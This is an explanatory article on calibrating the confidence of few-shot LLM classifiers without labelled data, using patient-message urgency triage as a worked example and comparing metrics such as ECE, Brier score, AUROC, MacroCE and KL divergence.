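# Label-free confidence calibration for few-shot classification with large language models, and why it matters in high-risk decisions

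## What confidence means in few-shot classification

Label-free confidence calibration means adjusting a language model's confidence to match how often the model is right, without a set of labelled examples from the task to calibrate on. In few-shot classification, a person shows the model a handful of worked examples and asks it to sort new texts into the same classes. The model returns a class and, in many set-ups, a probability for that class. That probability is often too high for a user to rely on when deciding which answers to act on and which to check.

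Primary care teams receive more and more written messages from patients, and medical assistants or care coordinators usually read them before a physician does. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes growing interest in tools that scan these messages and flag the urgent ones. Suppose a clinic wants to sort incoming messages into two classes, urgent and routine.

### How a language model classifies

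A language model predicts the next token. Tokens are the units into which the model splits text: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 1.39 higher than another's is about four times as probable. To write a longer text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

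Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well, which produces a post-trained model. The chatbots the public uses are post-trained.

Either kind of model can classify. The user writes a prompt such as this one:

```
Message: My chest has felt tight since this morning and I am short of breath.
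Class: urgent

Message: Could you post me a copy of my vaccination record?
Class: routine

Message: I started the new tablets on Monday and now my lips are swelling.
Class:
```

Each completed pair is a demonstration. The third message has no class yet, so the model classifies it by predicting the next token. The demonstrations act only through the prompt and don't change the model's parameters, which is why researchers call the technique in-context learning. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, used a template much like this one to test whether one sentence follows from another, and added an instruction to answer with one of the allowed words. They tried up to 15 demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B did best with one demonstration on all three of their datasets, and Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. For triage, *Leveraging Large Language Models for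 Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* includes a prompt that asks GPT-4o to sort patient portal messages by urgency.

### Reading off the class probabilities

Suppose that after the final "Class:" the model gives the token "urgent" a probability of 0.60 and "routine" 0.15. The remaining 0.25 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. To get class probabilities, the user keeps only the two label words and divides each probability by their sum, 0.75. This gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 for urgent and 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20 for routine. A softmax over the two logits alone gives the same result.

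The division assumes that the discarded 0.25 has no bearing on the class, which can be wrong. If "emergency" holds 0.10 of it, most readers would count that towards urgent, and the class probability would rise to 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different words for the same thing compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a correct option can score too low because its synonyms take some of its share. A partial remedy is to add up the probabilities of each label word's spellings. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does this for versions with and without a capital letter and a leading space. In those experiments, instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on the allowed words, so the discarded remainder should matter more for base models.

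Label words do not always fit into one token. A Llama-family tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES", as *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) records. The probability of the whole label is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In practice one adds logarithms:

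L(label) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Dikaios and colleagues compute this sum for every allowed label, exponentiate the sums and divide each by their total.

Many researchers look only at a label's first token. *Subjective*, for instance, may split into "subject" and "ive". *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that once the label had appeared in one demonstration, the model gave "ive" a probability of about 0.9998 after "subject", so the first token held practically all the information. This shortcut fails when two labels begin with the same token, so *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) uses the shortest run of opening tokens that distinguishes each label from the others. Even when the first tokens differ, the most likely one occasionally belongs to a different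 label from the most likely full label, which is why *Stability Regimes* records both.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, arrange the labels as a tree. Their example has four banking classes: card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred. At the root the model chooses between "card" and "cash". On the "card" branch it chooses between "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in", and after "_in" only "_transit" remains, so it gets probability 1. At each fork they apply the softmax only to the permitted continuations, then multiply the probabilities along the path. If "card" gets 0.9 and "_in" gets 0.5, card_in_transit gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45.

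These two recipes can disagree. Suppose the clinic names its classes "urgent" and "non-urgent", and the tokenizer splits the second into "non" and "-urgent". The model gives "urgent" 0.4 and "non" 0.4, but after "non" it gives "-urgent" only 0.5, with the rest going to continuations such as "-emergency". Adding the tokens' log-probabilities and normalising at the end compares 0.4 with 0.2, so "urgent" gets 0.67. In the tree, "-urgent" is the only permitted continuation of "non", so its probability becomes 1 and the two classes tie at 0.50. Demonstrations shrink the difference because they show the model the exact form of each label, but a confidence figure is still hard to interpret without knowing which recipe produced it.

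### When the interface returns no probabilities

All of this requires token probabilities, which are not available from some of the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can be switched off in cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability setting as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

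One substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 17 of 20 answers are "urgent", the estimated probability is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.08. This estimates the model's own probabilities only if the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, stays at 1; lower settings inflate the share of the most likely answer. If the model reasons before answering, the share averages over different lines of reasoning, whereas a token probability read after one line of reasoning depends on that line. The drawback is that repeated sampling costs more. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a setting that returns up to 128 answers to one request, but the user pays for the tokens of all of them.

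The other substitute is to have the model state its confidence as a number, which takes little compute but gives coarse estimates. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B for its confidence when classifying film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. It gave only eight distinct values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. A user who sets aside the least confident predictions for checking therefore has few cut-offs to choose from. Setting aside 23.6% of the predictions left the rest 97.9% accurate, and the next available cut-off raised accuracy to 98.7% but set aside 39.7%. Sampling can be coarser still. When the researchers drew four answers per text, with two classes, the share of the most common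 answer could only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

### Confidence and calibration

However the class probabilities are computed, the predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. In the example, the prediction is urgent and the confidence is 0.80. With two classes, confidence based on normalised probabilities is never below 0.5.

A model is calibrated when, for every level of confidence c,

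P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If the model classifies 200 messages with confidence 0.9 and 180 of the predictions are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 150 are right, its accuracy is 75% and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Calibration is defined for groups of predictions. A single message is either urgent or not, so one outcome cannot show that 0.9 was the wrong confidence.

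*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this absolute reading of confidence from a relative one, called discrimination, in which the score only has to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. A model can have either property without the other.

Measured gaps between confidence and accuracy are large. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gap across groups. Using a smoothed version of ECE, Dhar and colleagues found an average error of 25.7 percentage points for Phi-4-mini-instruct and 10.2 for Qwen-3.5-9B over eight classification tasks with randomly chosen demonstrations. Adding demonstrations generally raised accuracy, but calibration error did not change consistently and grew on some tasks. Alternatives to token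 probabilities also have large errors. For Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues report an ECE of 23.5 points for stated confidence, 28.3 for token probabilities and 29.6 for the share of sampled answers.

A model's confidence in an answer depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, changing only the text before each answer. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Most of the answers were free-form, with no fixed list of labels to normalise over, so the shift may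 well be smaller in two-class classification. Still, a correction worked out for one prompt cannot simply be applied to another.

### Why few-shot users lack labels

Checking the equation above requires labels, because someone has to know which predictions were right. Few-shot users seldom have enough labels, which is usually why they chose a few-shot prompt; a clinic with thousands of labelled messages could train a classifier instead. Labelling also takes expert time. Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, needed two nephrologists to triage 150 messages for a test of ChatGPT, and even 150 is few for calibration. If 40 of them fell near confidence 0.9, the observed accuracy in that group would have a standard error of almost five percentage points. Practices with the worst backlogs are often short of the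 staff who would do the labelling. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, noted that earlier work had tuned its prompts and settings on many held-out labelled examples, which few-shot users would seldom have. Without those examples, the remaining selection methods did only marginally better than choosing at random.

### Three meanings of "label-free"

Researchers use "label-free" and "unsupervised" for methods with quite different needs.

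In the strictest sense, a label-free method uses no labels and no other data from the task. Geng and colleagues describe one such method, contextual calibration. It replaces the patient's message with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and measures the resulting class probabilities. Any preference for "urgent" in these probabilities cannot come from a message, so the method divides it out. The demonstrations in the prompt still have labels, but the method never checks a prediction against them.

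Other methods need unlabelled inputs from the task, in this case real messages that nobody has sorted. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024) places such inputs in the prompt next to the one being classified. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains the model on them, using several of the model's own answers to each question in place of labels. In experiments with 600 training texts, *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) reports that its methods using unlabelled data consistently made fewer errors than calibration with meaningless inputs, and that a simple correction fitted on the labels of the same texts made fewer still.

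In its loosest sense, "label-free" covers any method that needs no labels for the target task beyond those of the demonstrations already in the prompt. Such a method can check how well the model predicts each demonstration's label before seeing it. Dhar and colleagues work under this rule, but they first trained their calibrator, a small separate network, on ten other classification tasks with full labels. The term therefore does not rule out using labels from other tasks.

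A method that is label-free in any of these senses still needs labels for evaluation. The test-time method above cut ECE by an average of 70.8% across eight benchmarks, and computing that figure required the correct answers. Dhar and colleagues likewise scored their calibrator on 300 labelled test inputs in each of ten runs for most tasks. The clinic has no labelled test set, so it would have to trust that benchmark results hold for its own messages.

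## Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a hospital group labels 1,000 patient messages as a test set for the clinic and runs the few-shot classifier on them. The classifier gives 600 messages a confidence of 0.95 and gets 480 of them (80%) right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 240 (60%) right. Its overall accuracy is 72%, and it is overconfident at both levels. Researchers use several metrics to summarize such results in one number, and a classifier can do well on one metric and badly on another.

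### Expected calibration error

The groups of predictions that ECE averages over are called bins, and each counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, accₘ is the share of right predictions in the bin and confₘ is their mean confidence. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice. Only two of them hold any of the clinic's predictions, so

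ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

Some papers write this ECE as 0.11 and others as 11 percentage points. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it does not show on its own whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, as it does here, ECE equals the mean confidence minus the overall accuracy, 0.83 − 0.72 = 0.11.

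Now take a classifier that predicts the same classes but always gives a confidence of 0.72. All its predictions fall into one bin, where 72% are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Yet a nurse with time to check 200 messages would have no reason to pick any message over another. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) tried this on a real system that answers questions by extracting phrases from Wikipedia. They gave every test answer a confidence equal to the system's accuracy on separate development data. On the Natural Questions dataset, this cut ECE from 30.4 points to 2.0, lower than any of the calibration methods they tested. It also had the lowest ECE on HotpotQA, which the system was not trained on, although the ECE there was 11.3 points because the system was much less accurate.

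### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows the individual gaps that ECE averages. For each bin, it plots the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. Predictions in bins on the diagonal are calibrated, and those in bins below it are overconfident. The clinic's classifier has points at (0.95, 0.80) and (0.65, 0.60), both below the diagonal. The constant classifier has a single point on the diagonal, at (0.72, 0.72). *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the diagram to Murphy and Winkler in 1977 and ECE to Naeini and colleagues in 2015.

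The points in a reliability diagram do not show how many predictions each one represents, so researchers often add a histogram of confidence. The histogram matters a good deal for language models. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes both plots for LLaMA, a family of base models, with four demonstrations in the prompt. On two multiple-choice question sets, nearly all the predictions of the larger models had a confidence above 0.8, so any point at lower confidence represents only a few cases.

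With two classes, a reliability diagram can also be drawn in two ways. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes the traditional version, which bins cases by the predicted probability of one class, say "urgent", and plots the share of cases that belong to it. The version for any number of classes bins cases by the model's confidence in the class it predicts, which can hide errors. Suppose a model predicts "urgent" for 100 messages and "routine" for another 100, always with confidence 0.9, and gets 80 of the urgent predictions and all the routine ones right. It is right on 180 of 200 messages, or 90%, so it looks calibrated by confidence. But 80% of the messages given a 0.9 probability of "urgent" are urgent, and none of those given 0.1 are, so the model is miscalibrated at both values. A clinic that fears missed urgent messages more than false alarms needs the diagram by class.

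### Bins, sample size and smooth ECE

ECE depends on the bin boundaries. Suppose half the predictions have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the other half have confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.95. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each is off by 10 points, and ECE is 0.10. With five, they share the bin from 0.8 to 1, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, and ECE is 0.

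Bins can also have equal numbers of predictions instead of equal widths, which avoids near-empty bins when most confidences are close to 1. Si and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on their data.

Small samples are a more serious problem for anyone short of labels. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) explains that a bin's observed accuracy settles around its true value only as the number of cases in the bin grows. ECE takes absolute values, so chance deviations in either direction add to the total instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.8 is tested on 300 cases in ten bins of 30. Each bin's accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average, so the measured ECE will be about 0.06 although the true error is 0. With 50 cases in five bins, the measured ECE would be about 0.10, so a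 clinic that got that result from 50 labelled messages could not tell whether its classifier was miscalibrated.

Smoothing is one way to reduce the dependence on bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) adds random noise to the model's logits before calculating the error. It proves that the expected difference between the estimate and the true smoothed value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(nσ), where n is the number of cases and σ is the scale of the noise. Halving this bound at a given σ takes four times as many cases. Less noise keeps the measure closer to the original model but requires more data, so evaluators still have to choose σ.

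Smooth ECE, the metric that Dhar and colleagues report, removes that choice. It starts from the residual of each prediction, oᵢ − cᵢ, where cᵢ is the confidence and oᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. At each confidence level t it adds up the residuals, giving most weight to predictions whose confidence is near t, and then it adds up the absolute values over all levels:

smooth ECE = ∫ | (1/n) Σᵢ K(t, cᵢ) (oᵢ − cᵢ) | dt

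The weight K is a bell curve. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the curve is reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the possible range, and its width is the value at which smooth ECE equals the width. A binary search finds this value, so two teams with the same predictions get the same figure. For the clinic's classifier, the weighted residuals are negative at every level, so none cancel and smooth ECE is 0.11, the same as before. For the example in which the two groups are wrong in opposite directions, smooth ECE is about 0.06, between the 0.10 obtained with ten bins and the 0 obtained with five.

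The constant classifier also has a smooth ECE of 0, so smoothing doesn't solve this problem. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes the related objection that the plots accompanying smooth ECE don't show sharpness, roughly how far confidences spread out, which made it hard to compare two recalibration methods that differed in sharpness. The paper's own diagrams show calibration and sharpness together, using the Brier score among other measures.

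### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A correct prediction at confidence 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025, and a wrong one has 0.9025. The clinic's classifier scores 0.2065, slightly worse than the constant classifier's 0.2016, even though the constant classifier cannot tell one message from another.

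The reason becomes clear when the score is split up. In a group of predictions with confidence c and accuracy a, the average squared difference is a(1 − a) + (a − c)². The term a(1 − a) is small when the group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it rewards a model for sorting its predictions into groups of different accuracy. The term (a − c)² is the squared calibration gap. For the clinic's classifier,

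Brier = [0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24] + [0.6 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.0025] = 0.1920 + 0.0145 = 0.2065

The constant classifier has one group with accuracy 0.72, so its score is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, with no calibration gap. The clinic's classifier separates its predictions into groups with 80% and 60% accuracy, which lowers its score by 0.0096 relative to the constant classifier, but its overconfidence raises the score by 0.0145. Replacing its confidence of 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.65 with 0.60 would remove that increase while keeping the two groups separate. The classifier would then be calibrated as well as discriminating, and its score would fall to 0.1920, the best of the three.

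Some published Brier scores use a different scale. Dhar and colleagues add up the squared differences for all the classes rather than for the predicted class alone. This doubles the score when there are two classes and gives it a maximum of 2. Their average of 0.646 for Phi-4-mini-instruct with randomly chosen demonstrations is therefore not directly comparable with the figures above.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means every right prediction ranks above every wrong one, and chance gives 0.5. Two thirds of the clinic's right predictions and three sevenths of its wrong ones have confidence 0.95. A right prediction therefore outranks a wrong one with probability 2/3 × 4/7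 = 8/21 and ties with probability 10/21, so AUROC is 8/21 + 5/21, or 0.62. The constant classifier scores 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the recalibrated classifier also scores 0.62. It is useful alongside ECE but a poor substitute for it, because a model could report every confidence 30 points too high and have the same AUROC. Two models' AUROCs are also hard to compare if the models make different mistakes, because each AUROC is then computed on a different set of right and wrong predictions. Many papers instead use AUROC to measure how well the probability of a class ranks cases in that class above other cases. For the clinic, that would be how well the probability of "urgent" ranks urgent messages above routine ones.

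### MacroCE

Si and colleagues wanted a calibration metric that a constant classifier could not win. Their macro-average calibration error (MacroCE) takes the average shortfall of confidence from 1 over the right predictions, the average confidence over the wrong predictions, and the mean of the two:

MacroCE = ½ × [mean of (1 − c) over right predictions + mean of c over wrong predictions]

MacroCE gives correct and wrong predictions equal total weight, however rare the wrong ones are. A classifier that assigns the same confidence to every prediction therefore scores 0.5, or 50 points, whatever that confidence is. On Natural Questions, such a classifier had an excellent ECE of 2.0 but a MacroCE of 50.0, worse than the uncalibrated system's 44.5. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on labelled data, cut ECE from 30.4 to 4.7 but MacroCE only from 44.5 to 42.5.

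If R is the mean confidence of the correct predictions and W that of the wrong ones, then MacroCE = ½ × [1 − (R − W)]. Because it depends only on the difference between the two means, lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Despite its name, it therefore measures separation and not calibration. For the clinic's classifier, R is 0.850 and W is 0.779, which gives 0.464. For the recalibrated classifier, R is 0.733 and W is 0.686, which gives 0.476. The overconfident version thus gets a better MacroCE than the calibrated one. Exaggerating the confidences further, by replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.65 with 0.5, would lower MacroCE to 0.440 but raise ECE to 0.16.

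One argument for MacroCE is that overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin can offset each other under ECE, and *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) adopts the metric for this reason. This offsetting is a flaw when a wide bin merges groups with different confidences, as in the example with five bins. But MacroCE also treats a right answer at 0.8 confidence as 20 points underconfident and a wrong answer at 0.8 as 80 points overconfident. Under the ordinary definition of calibration, neither is an error if four out of five answers at 0.8 are right.

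Si and colleagues also tested which metric agrees better with people's use of confidence. Twenty participants, five in each of four conditions, judged whether each of 100 answers was right. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted. The F1 was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with the raw confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with the researchers' own method. That method gives an answer confidence 1 if versions of the model saved during training mostly agree on it and 0 otherwise. It scores better than temperature scaling on MacroCE but worse on ECE, so the participants' results agree better with MacroCE. However, the study is small, and the task of accepting or rejecting answers by design rewards a confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. A user who needs to weigh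 a 70% chance against a 95% chance gains little from a confidence that is only 0 or 1, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need intermediate values.

### Indiscriminate miscalibration

*Calibrate to Discriminate* claims that a failure similar to the constant classifier's occurs in few-shot prompting, where a model's confidence varies but is unrelated to whether it is right. The paper calls this indiscriminate miscalibration. It can occur when the model is underconfident as well as when it is overconfident.

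To show that ECE misses the pattern, the paper presents two simulated reliability diagrams with the same ECE and the same accuracy. In one, accuracy is equal at every level of confidence. In the other, accuracy rises with confidence but remains off the diagonal. A small example shows how this can happen. Two models each give half their predictions a confidence of 0.95 and half 0.75:

| | Right at 0.95 | Right at 0.75 | Overall accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
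|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Discriminating model | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Both models are overconfident throughout, so each has an ECE of 0.15, the mean confidence of 0.85 minus the accuracy of 0.70, however the errors are distributed. After recalibration, the discriminating model's confidences become 0.80 and 0.60, which still help a nurse decide what to check. The indiscriminate model's confidence becomes 0.70 for every message, as with the constant classifier.

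MacroCE does react to the pattern, because the right and wrong predictions then have the same mean confidence. *Calibrate to Discriminate* adds a measure that compares the whole distributions and not just their means. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the confidences of right and wrong predictions:

KL = Σ P(c | right) × log [P(c | right) / P(c | wrong)]

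The sum runs over the confidence levels c. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The paper illustrates the gain with a simulation in which right predictions have a mean confidence of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.45, once with narrow distributions and once with wide ones. MacroCE is 0.40 in both cases. If the distributions are roughly normal with the same standard deviation s, the divergence is (0.65 − 0.45)² / (2s²), which is 2 when s is 0.1 and 0.5 when s is 0.2. The wide distributions overlap far more, so a confidence cut-off lets through more errors.

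AUROC also reflects this difference, falling from about 0.92 to 0.76. Unlike the KL divergence, it shows whether the model is more confident when right or when wrong. A model that was systematically more confident when wrong would also have a large KL divergence, but its AUROC would be below 0.5. The divergence is also awkward to estimate from small samples, because it becomes infinite if some level of confidence contains right predictions but no wrong ones.

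For the three versions of the clinic's classifier, the five metrics come out as follows, with natural logarithms in the divergence:

| | Original (0.95 and 0.65) | Constant (0.72) | Recalibrated (0.80 and 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2065 | 0.2016 | 0.1920 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| MacroCE (lower is better) | 0.464 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
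| KL divergence (higher is better) | 0.115 | 0 | 0.115 |

The evidence for this comes from five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models on five tasks: news topics, question types, financial sentiment, emotions and hate speech. In reliability diagrams averaged over the tasks, accuracy was much the same at high and low confidence, both without demonstrations and with ten. In some cases the less confident predictions were right more often. The researchers suggest that the model's probabilities are not comparable between inputs because it handles each input separately and has never been trained on the task. Their remedy therefore places other unlabelled inputs in the prompt. They tested only one family of models, and the pattern is not universal. As Merdjanovska and colleagues set aside more of Qwen3-32B's least confident answers on film reviews, the accuracy of the rest rose, so confidence was related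 to correctness in that test.

### The effect of more demonstrations

Demonstrations teach the model the task, and it would be natural to expect its confidence to improve along with its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with LLaMA, drawing the demonstrations at random from training data, repeating each experiment ten times and calculating ECE with ten bins. These are their results for the version with 30 billion parameters, as accuracy / ECE in percentage points:

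| Task | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 60.7 / 8.3 | 93.0 / 16.3 | 94.0 / 13.9 | 96.4 / 11.2 | 96.4 / 8.0 |
| CB (inference) | 50.0 / 6.9 | 69.6 / 31.2 | 78.9 / 21.6 | 81.4 / 19.2 | 79.6 / 18.1 |
| RTE (inference) | 67.2 / 2.3 | 74.2 / 5.1 | 74.7 / 6.0 | 74.8 / 4.8 | 75.2 / 5.8 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 37.0 / 26.1 | 83.0 / 4.3 | 81.7 / 4.9 | 82.1 / 4.9 | 85.5 / 4.7 |

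Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first worsens and then improves as more demonstrations are added. SST-2 and CB follow this pattern, although on CB the calibration error with eight demonstrations is still more than twice the error with none. On RTE, calibration worsens and hardly recovers, and on AGNews a single demonstration removes most of the error.

The rise on SST-2 also comes mainly from underconfidence. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong predictions. With one demonstration the model was wrong on 7% of the reviews, so at least 9 of the 16.3 points must come from underconfidence. The model had become much more accurate, but its confidence had not risen to match, so the higher ECE was not a reason to trust it less.

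Adding demonstrations improves results partly because the demonstrations differ from one another. On SST-2, the 7-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 95.4% and an ECE of 6.4 points with eight different demonstrations, compared with 82.0% and 11.1 points with one demonstration repeated eight times.

Zhang and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated more steeply when the demonstrations included written explanations and the model had to explain itself before answering. On the multiple-choice dataset Commonsense QA, ECE rose from 4.8 points with no demonstrations to 23.2 with one and 28.9 with eight, while accuracy rose from 35.6% to 65.3%. Larger models and more demonstrations also increased the proportion of wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence.

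Results for post-trained models are also mixed. In *Calibrate to Discriminate*, all five Llama models had both a higher F1 and a higher ECE with ten demonstrations than with none. For Llama 2 7B, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.46 and ECE from 35 to 46 points. Three demonstrations worked better than ten for that model, giving an F1 of 0.54 and an ECE of 36 points. For Llama 3 70B, going from none to ten raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.80 and ECE from 17 to 19 points.

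Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with three on seven datasets, using Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters. With three demonstrations, ECE fell markedly on only two datasets, from 23.1 to 12.9 points when detecting the intent of banking queries and from 31.8 to 27.1 on hate speech. It rose from 14.2 to 18.3 on film reviews with five classes and from 43.2 to 47.6 on party manifestos. These figures deserve limited weight because the paper also reports ECEs of 81 to 92 points on SST-2 and RTE at accuracies of 87% to 95%, which is impossible for the confidence of the predicted class. With two classes, that confidence is between 0.5 and 1, so it differs from the outcome by at most 50 points for a correct prediction and 100 for a wrong one, and ECE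 cannot exceed 57 at 87% accuracy. The same problem may have affected the other five datasets.

Dhar and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence, using newer models and smooth ECE. Two of their tasks show that the error can move erratically while accuracy rises or holds steady. On WikiToxic, which asks whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic, the error fluctuated sharply at the highest numbers of demonstrations. On When2Call, which asks whether an assistant should call a tool, it grew while accuracy stayed stable. Averaged over eight tasks and three models (Phi-4-mini-instruct, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen-3.5-9B), smooth ECE fell slightly, from 19.0 points with 3 to 10 demonstrations to 18.1 with 5 to 15. Some of the movement from one number of demonstrations to the next must be noise, because with 300 test inputs per run, the error of Phi-4-mini-instruct had a standard deviation of about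 2 points between runs.

The choice of demonstrations made a larger difference than their number. When Dhar and colleagues gave Phi-4-mini-instruct the labelled examples most similar to each test input, average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 69.8% and smooth ECE fell from 25.7 to 18.3 points. The gain was greatest on WildGuard, a 15-class dataset for testing safety filters, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 55.2% and smooth ECE fell from 46.5 to 24.9 points. On Amazon reviews that may contain counterfactual statements, similar examples made both measures slightly worse. The method also needs a large stock of labelled examples to choose from, which a few-shot user does not have.

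## Why high-risk decisions need calibrated confidence

A classifier's confidence matters most when a wrong decision could seriously harm someone. Leaving an urgent message until Monday may put a patient in danger, while calling back right away about a vaccination record takes a nurse only a few minutes. To weigh these two mistakes, the clinic needs to know how likely the message is to be urgent, which the few-shot classifier estimates. If that estimate is far enough off, the clinic can follow a sensible rule and still make the wrong choice.

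### Thresholds set by the costs of error

Let p be the probability that a message is urgent. The clinic can escalate the message, so that a doctor looks at it at once, or leave it in the ordinary queue. Leaving an urgent message is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Escalating a routine one is a false positive, with cost C_FP. If the right action counts as free, then

expected cost of leaving = p × C_FN

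expected cost of escalating = (1 − p) × C_FP

Escalating is cheaper when the first line exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the clinic judges a missed urgent message to be nine times as bad as a needless escalation, so that C_FN is 9 and C_FP is 1. The threshold is then 1/10, and the clinic should escalate any message with more than a 10% chance of being urgent. Only the ratio of C_FN to C_FP affects the threshold, so their units don't matter. The clinic has to choose this ratio by weighing harm to patients against staff time, because a classifier can't determine it.

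Choosing the more probable of two classes is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, give the standard result that this threshold produces the fewest errors when the probabilities are right. It treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so a clinic that reads only the label from a few-shot prompt does too, probably without meaning to. A message with a 0.3 probability of being urgent gets the label "routine", even though the clinic considers missing an urgent message harmful enough to justify escalation at that probability. Telling the model to err on the side of caution may help, but it shifts the probabilities by an unknown amount.

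Now suppose the model gives each of 100 messages a 0.04 probability of being urgent. If that is right, 4 are urgent. Leaving all 100 costs 4 × 9 = 36 and escalating them all costs 96, so the clinic leaves them. But if 15 are actually urgent, leaving them all costs 15 × 9 = 135, while escalating them would have cost 85, so miscalibration adds 50 to the cost. The opposite error wastes effort on needless escalations. If the model gives 0.15 and the true share is 0.04, the clinic escalates all 100 messages at a cost of 96, when leaving them would have cost 36.

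In general, if a group of messages has a true rate q and the threshold is t, a decision on the wrong side of the threshold costs an extra

|q − t| × (C_FP + C_FN)

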